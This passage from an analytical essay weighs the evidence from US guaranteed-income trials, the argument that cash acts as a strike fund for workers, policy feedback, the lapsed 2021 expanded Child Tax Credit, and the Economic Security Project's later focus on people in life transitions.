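Vivalt and colleagues also found no improvement in job quality, which they had asked about in detail. Foster had said on Denizen that people with a guaranteed income would keep working but "have a better say over what type of work they do". Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but no more likely to start one.

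In OpenResearch's study, wellbeing rose in the first year but was back at the control group's level in the second and third. The gains also faded in Stockton, where SEED's first year came before the pandemic and its second during it. OpenResearch's payments, however, began during the pandemic and continued into the recovery. People may simply get used to the money, in which case the pandemic only partly explains SEED's second year.

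Other trials have paid less:

| Trial | Payment | Length | Paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockton | $500 a month | 2 years | No significant change |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Moderate fall |
| Baby's First Years | $333 a month | 6 years | No effect on mothers' employment |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 a month | 10 months | No significant change |
| Compton, California | About $450 a month | 2 years | Moderate fall in income apart from the payments |
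| Atlanta | $500 a month | 1 year | No change in employment |

None of the later trials in the table found the rise in work that Tubbs and Foster celebrated. Most found no change, although small trials can easily miss a drop of a few percentage points.

The best test of whether cash changes children's lives is Baby's First Years, which enrolled low-income mothers in four US cities soon after they gave birth and paid one group $333 a month and the other $20. Many supporters of cash had expected more than its researchers reported in 2025, which was that the children in the two groups did not differ significantly at age four in language, executive function (planning and self-control) or behavior.

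The recent results from Georgia are better. Atlanta paid 300 residents with incomes up to twice the poverty level, 275 of whom were evaluated. *Can political leadership help move guaranteed income from temporary pilots* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that recipients were more than twice as likely as a comparison group to be able to afford a $400 emergency, and 25% less likely to carry medical debt. The emergency finding is close to Stockton's first-year result, which makes it one of the more believable findings.

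In Her Hands, another Georgia program, gave 654 low-income women $20,400 each over two years. Roll, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) found in *Addressing nutrition and food insecurity among black households in Georgia* that 40% of recipients had high or marginal food security (little or no trouble getting enough food), against 14% of a comparison group. The effect grew in the second year. CSPI, a nutrition advocacy group, disclosed that the researchers worked under contract to the fund that ran the program, but bias alone seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 26 points.

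Cash seems to be good for buying food and absorbing financial shocks, the effects one would most expect. There is much weaker evidence that it makes people lastingly happier, gets them better jobs or helps their children develop.

### Does it matter if people work less?

Joshua Bandoch and Corinth argued in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (November 2026) that a UBI would discourage work, risk higher inflation and add trillions to federal spending. They preferred work incentives, training and apprenticeships. Mureithi gave the advocates' reply the same week, arguing that employment in Atlanta did not change, so the assumption that cash discourages work is wrong.

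The largest trial supports the critics on work. Earnings fell by more as its three years went on, and a permanent income might change people's plans more than a temporary one. But the fall was moderate, about 5% or 6% of income and hours, which is far from a mass exit from work. The trials don't support either side on inflation, because giving a thousand people extra money doesn't affect prices, and no pilot raises the taxes that a national program would need.

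Warren's moral claims don't depend on who is right about this. If dignity belongs to persons and not to wage work, an extra hour of leisure for a low-paid worker is not a failure of the policy. His claim that adults should choose how to spend their money would also stand even if every trial found no effect on health or employment. Vivalt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that the main benefits of cash are more choice over how people use their time and higher consumption. But the moral claims don't settle how large the payment should be, or whether the same money would do more good if spent on public childcare.

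Warren's other claims on Denizen can be tested. He said recipients spend the money on necessities and debts, and the records broadly support him, though they cover only the spending that was tracked. He also compared warnings about cash to old warnings about banning child labor and raising the minimum wage, when "the sky didn't fall". Cash payments haven't led to disaster so far either, but nobody has yet tried paying everyone enough to live on.

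Tubbs and Foster defended cash by claiming that it gets people into jobs. This was good publicity in 2021, but it accepted the standard Warren rejects, that aid to the poor should be judged by whether it makes them work. It also made the case for cash easier to attack when a bigger trial found that recipients worked a little less.

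## Cash as bargaining power and the attempt to make it permanent

Warren, Foster and Erica Smiley, the executive director of the union rights group Jobs With Justice, expect unconditional cash to lead some people to quit bad jobs. Critics worry that recipients will quit their jobs, but the three count leaving a bad job as a benefit. They made this case in Economic Security Project's essay *Guaranteed Income and Worker Power* (2021), which calls guaranteed income a permanent strike fund. An ordinary strike fund is money a union saves to pay its members while they are on strike.

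### A strike fund for everyone

A worker with no savings has to accept almost any job on offer, and employers know it. A monthly payment that doesn't depend on her job slightly raises the lowest wage she would accept, which economists call her reservation wage. She can turn down a bad job, leave one, or hold out longer in a strike. Most workers won't need to do any of these things, because an employer who thinks they might already has a reason to pay more.

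The three cited the pandemic as evidence. The federal government had paid out roughly $850 billion in unrestricted cash, and workers then seemed to become bolder. More than 3% of private-sector workers quit in April 2021, the highest rate in two decades of records, and in May the rate in leisure and hospitality was 5.3%. Retail workers' real hourly pay was about 4.6% higher than two years before. Cornell University had counted 442 labor actions so far that year, compared with 172 in all of 2020 and 52 in 2019. Warren and his co-authors rightly conceded that it "may be too early to draw conclusions".

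The labor actions are the weakest part of this evidence. Cornell's tracker launched in 2021, so its counts for earlier years are probably less complete. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts only stoppages of at least 1,000 workers, recorded 25 in 2019 and 16 in 2021. In *Guaranteed Income and Worker Power Roundtable* (2021), ESP's write-up of a discussion, the labor economist Heidi Shierholz told Warren that strikes had been rising before the pandemic and that even the best data on them were deeply inadequate.

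The quit rates are more solid evidence, but when employers are short of workers, people can also quit because a better job is waiting, whether or not they have savings. In *The Power of Cash*, a later ESP report, Lee and Neighly (2023) acknowledged the tight labor market and proposed federal cash as a further cause, while admitting that research on the link was limited. Their examples suggest that the labor market mattered more. They opened with the strikes of November 2022, when 48,000 academic workers walked out at the University of California, and cited a 53% rise in petitions for union elections in the year to September 2022. By then the stimulus checks and monthly child payments had stopped, but employers were still short of workers. Some households may still have had savings left from the payments.

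The two causes are hard to separate, because the cash helped to tighten the labor market. Warren argued in March 2023, at an event transcribed as the Aspen Institute's *The Promise of Guaranteed Income* (2023), that people spend the money, businesses need more staff, and wages rise. That is a fair account of 2021, when the government borrowed the money. A permanent income funded by taxes would add much less to demand, because the taxes would take out of the economy roughly what the payments put in. That would leave mainly the strike-fund effect, which depends on the size of the payment.

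Full-time work at $15 an hour comes to about $2,600 a month before tax. Stockton's monthly payment of $500 is about 19% of that, or roughly four days' pay. The United Auto Workers paid its strikers $500 a week in 2023. A worker who saved the whole Stockton payment for a year would have $6,000, or ten weeks' gross pay, but Warren is most concerned about workers who couldn't save that much. The money would help someone with a week's gap between jobs more than someone on a long strike.

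A real strike fund also pays only people who strike. A guaranteed income would go equally to strikers, colleagues who cross the picket line and replacement workers, so a union could not use it to organize. But it would reach the great majority of American workers, who have no union, and a little money would leave replacement workers freer to refuse the job.

Lee and Neighly distinguished between *exit*, leaving for a better job, and *voice*, organizing to improve the job one has. Cash seems to help more with exit. Of the nine workers they interviewed who were not forming a union, six had left jobs to start or strengthen their own business. In their St. Louis focus group, seven unionizing workers named fear of losing one's job as the biggest obstacle to organizing. Nearly all thought a guaranteed income would encourage more people to join in. But Sebrina Luckett, who worked at Amazon, added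 that organizers would have to keep educating workers "so people don't become complacent". Brishen Rogers's doubt about whether cash builds collective power is still reasonable.

At Aspen, Warren spoke of a "universal strike fund" and said that guaranteed income pushes up wages and improves working conditions, a stronger claim than the trials support. When Foster raised the criticism that it could subsidize poverty wages, he answered with the strike-fund argument. He saw the danger in a UBI that replaced other programs, which would undermine the power workers already get from them. He also defended food stamps, which were about to be cut, whereas his 2016 brief had left their future open.

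Warren did not think cash could replace unions. He said that passing and sustaining a guaranteed income would require organized labor, because countries don't get strong welfare states without strong labor movements. When he talked about persuading "our labor allies", Smiley objected, "We're not your allies. We are your base." This reasoning is somewhat circular, since cash is supposed to give workers power but they need power to win it. Warren also argued that a small program might create its own supporters, which offers a way around this problem.

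### The constituency Warren expected by 2030

When a policy creates a group of beneficiaries who then defend it, political scientists call this *policy feedback*. Warren said on Denizen that Social Security did not have supermajority support in 1935. It took decades to build up enough people who would fight for it that, by the 1980s, politicians were afraid to touch it. He suspected that by 2030 many Americans would "have a story to tell" about how a pilot or the child credit had changed their lives. He said whether they would then fight for the policy was "an interesting political science question".

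Social Security had advantages that the pilots lack. Michener (2023), in *Policy Feedback in the Pandemic*, traces its durability to older voters, organizations such as AARP, and a large federal agency with the staff to defend it. She also describes negative feedback, in which claiming cash welfare in states that run it harshly discourages people from taking part in politics. She thinks feedback is more likely when benefits last a long time, arrive promptly with little paperwork, and visibly come from the government. Pilots are small, usually last a year or two, and are often funded by a charity. If 250 pilots had each paid 500 people, they would have reached 125,000, or about one American in 2,700.

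Two experiments bear on Warren's question. In the OpenResearch trial, the cash did not significantly change how people voted, which party they favored or what policies they wanted, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. Recipients did think better of their state's governor, who had no role in the payments. The trial was precise enough to rule out a rise in turnout as large as the usual link between income and voting would imply, according to the abstract of *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the paper behind those findings.

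Finland's experiment offers more support for Warren's case. From 2017 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month for two years, even if they found work or didn't look for it. The control group received about the same amount in ordinary benefits, with the usual conditions. In *Policy feedback and voter turnout*, Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen found that turnout in local elections rose by about 3 percentage points, from a base of 36%, and that the effect persisted in national elections after the payments had ended. The increase seems to have come from people who stayed unemployed, and so had no more money than the control group. Freedom from the conditions apparently mattered more than the cash. That is encouraging for a public program but discouraging for privately funded pilots. However, higher turnout doesn't show that recipients voted for a basic income, and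 Finland let the experiment end on schedule.

### The Child Tax Credit that lapsed

The expanded Child Tax Credit tested the theory on a far larger scale. For 2021, Congress raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and paid half of it monthly from July to December. Parents with little or no income could claim the full amount for the first time. Previously, nearly half of Black and Latino children lived in families that earned too little to receive the full credit. The expanded credit reached about 62 million children. Child poverty fell to a record low of 5.2% and then rose to 12.4% in 2022, according to Brookings' *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism* (2026), although the end of other pandemic aid contributed to the increase.

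ESP campaigned to keep the expansion. Foster said on Denizen that "it's way harder to take something away when you give people something", and predicted that if Congress extended the credit for one more year, it would be really hard to take away after that. The White House first asked for an extension through 2025 and then settled for one year, but the bill died in the Senate in December 2021, as The National Interest's *Did the End of the Child Tax Credit Hurt Biden's Popularity?* recounts. Strictly speaking, Foster's forecast went untested. But families had already received six monthly payments, and these proved easy to take away because, unlike Social Security, the expanded credit would end unless Congress passed a law to extend it.

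Opponents had reasons beyond the suspicion of poor parents that Warren attributed to Senator Manchin. The expansion would have cost about $100 billion a year through 2025 and about $190 billion a year afterward, according to Washington Monthly's *Nancy Pelosi on the Child Tax Credit* (2021). Several moderate Democrats wanted new taxes to cover it so it wouldn't add to debt and inflation. Manchin also wanted to require parents to work. Lee and Neighly cited research that found no discernible drop in parents' employment in 2021, but six months of temporary payments can't show what parents would do if the payments were permanent.

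The public was lukewarm too. Good Authority's *Most Americans support Biden's expanded child tax credit, our research finds* reports that 57% of respondents in an August 2021 survey favored the credit and 21% opposed it, but food stamps had stronger support. A YouGov poll on making the expansion permanent found 30% in favor and 46% against.

While the checks were going out, recipients were more likely than other voters to approve of President Biden and the Democrats. Dandekar's *Expanded Child Tax Credit Research Summary*, which drew on 32 surveys with over 7,000 recipients, found that this advantage disappeared once the credit lapsed. Morning Consult's *Gauging the Impact of the Expanded Child Tax Credit's Expiration* (2022) found a similar shift in voting plans for Congress. In December 2021, 49% of recipients planned to vote Democratic, but by February only 44% did, while 43% planned to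 vote Republican. By April the Republicans led among recipients by 46% to 43%, according to The Week's *Voters who benefitted from Biden's expanded child tax credit now lean Republican*. But prices were rising fast in those months, and voters as a whole were evenly split in April, so recipients differed from them by only about three points.

*When Policy Shapes Perception* (Bastian and Harvey, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares families that lost a lot with families that lost little. Each $1,000 of lost credit lowered a family's score on the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment by about 1.7 points. A poor family with two school-age children lost about $6,000, which implies a drop of roughly 10 points. The effect lasted through 2024, even after accounting for inflation and interest rates. It also extended to families' views of the government's economic policies.

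People clearly noticed that the money had gone, but they became gloomy about the economy and the government in general, which is very different from organizing to get a program back. Any gratitude may also be short-lived. Rendleman and Yoder found that state versions of the Earned Income Tax Credit raised the vote share of the governors who introduced them, but only in the first years.

Michener thought in 2023 that it was too early to call policy feedback a failure. In July 2025 Congress permanently raised the maximum child credit, which dates from 1997, to $2,200, but it kept the rule that denies the full amount to the poorest parents. This supports the narrower conclusion that the credit has defenders, but too few people defend paying it unconditionally.

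ESP continued its campaign with a more cautious pitch. Economic Security Project (2023) tested arguments for a new expansion, and one of the strongest was that recipients had spent 90% of the money on essentials. Warren's defense of cash had placed more emphasis on people's freedom to spend it as they liked.

### From everyone to people in transition

Pilots still multiplied. Foster spoke of nearly a hundred in March 2023. By August 2026, the ESP report *Right on Time* (Hashash, Tellman and Semery-Palumbo, 2026) had counted more than 250 over the past decade, in 40 states and the District of Columbia. Many ran on one-time federal pandemic aid. Cambridge, Massachusetts, planned to use about $22 million of it to expand from 130 families to more than 2,000. Cities must spend the last of that aid by the end of 2026.

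Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have banned local guaranteed income programs, and in 2024 the Texas Supreme Court blocked one in Harris County after the state's attorney general argued that it was an unconstitutional gift of public money. Supporters of the bans say that payments without work encourage dependence on the government and waste taxpayers' money. Banning pilots early also makes strategic sense for opponents, whether or not legislators had this in mind, because the theory of policy feedback implies that a program is easier to stop before it has many beneficiaries. Kresge Foundation's *Making Cash Policy Stick*, a funder's account of ESP's work, describes direct cash as "becoming harder to undo", though the bans are an obstacle to new programs in four states.

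Cook County, Illinois, by contrast, has committed $7.5 million to a permanent program. Warren had told the Aspen audience earlier that he was "very, very pleased" that the county board's president, Toni Preckwinkle, was looking for permanent revenue for its pilot. The pilot paid 3,250 households $500 a month for two years. At that rate, $7.5 million would cover 1,250 households for a year, before any administrative costs, in a county of about five million people.

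ESP's proposals have narrowed. In 2016 Warren wanted an income for everyone, and by 2021 ESP was campaigning for families with children. ESP's *The Resilience Factor* (2025) argued for cash as a health measure for young families. After the disappointing results from Baby's First Years, ESP wrote that cash is "not a cure all", which was less enthusiastic than its launch essay. Hashash and colleagues now propose building cash policy around transitions, such as the birth of a child, a layoff, release from prison or leaving foster care. They believe that cash has its largest effects at these moments, and that the public already accepts that people deserve help then.

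Hashash and colleagues' claim about effects is plausible, but they haven't shown it. A proper test would give the same payment to similar people, some at a moment of transition and others at an ordinary time. They instead compare programs that differed in size, length and what researchers measured, and some of the results are weak. For example, they report that homelessness among young people leaving foster care in New York fell from 13% to 1%, but that is a before-and-after figure, and they mention in an endnote that official records showed similarly low shelter use in a control group.

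A randomized trial in Philadelphia is much better evidence. About 3 in 100 households that received cash for rent experienced homelessness, compared with about 7 in 100 that received no help. But the households came from waiting lists for housing aid, where families nationally wait two and a half years on average for a voucher, so their situation was closer to lasting poverty than to a transition. Baby's First Years paid mothers during one of life's biggest transitions, having a baby, and found no significant effect on children's development. Hashash and colleagues reply that $333 a month was unlikely to change such long-run outcomes, and that the mothers did spend more on things like books and diapers. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, had concluded more modestly from the trials that temporary payments do not transform recipients' lives and that the results do not support the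 claims of either ardent supporters or detractors.

Warren treated American ideas about who deserves help as an obstacle to overcome, whereas ESP now proposes to work within them. The new plan also fits poorly with both of his political arguments. A worker in a steady job would get no monthly payment and so would have no strike fund, although the promise of cash after a layoff might make her a little braver. Payments would also end once a recipient's transition was over, while Michener's conditions for feedback include benefits that last. Unemployment insurance suggests that a program can last even if its recipients come and go. It has survived since 1935, perhaps because most workers can imagine needing it.

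ESP would pay for transition programs first with money that governments already have, including child welfare and workforce budgets and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the federal welfare grant to states. It has also proposed using local taxes. Using existing budgets avoids a fight over new spending, but it could help some poor families at the expense of others, because states already spend much of their TANF money on services such as childcare and preschool. TANF also attaches work requirements and time limits to ongoing cash, though not to payments that address a specific crisis and last no more than four months. Local taxes would bring in new money, but only where voters and state law allow it.

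Warren did not write the transition plan. His detailed statements on strategy date from 2021 and 2023, when he urged supporters to push states and cities to go "from pilots to policy" and defended a guaranteed income for workers in general. Rx Kids, which he advises, may be the existing program that comes closest to reconciling his ideas with ESP's. In Flint, Michigan, it offered every pregnant woman $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month through the baby's first year, with no income test. The payments are tied to a transition, but everyone in the city who goes through it can receive them. Hashash and colleagues report that preterm births fell by 18% and admissions to newborn intensive care by 29%, though there was no randomized control group because the program was open to every expectant mother in the city.
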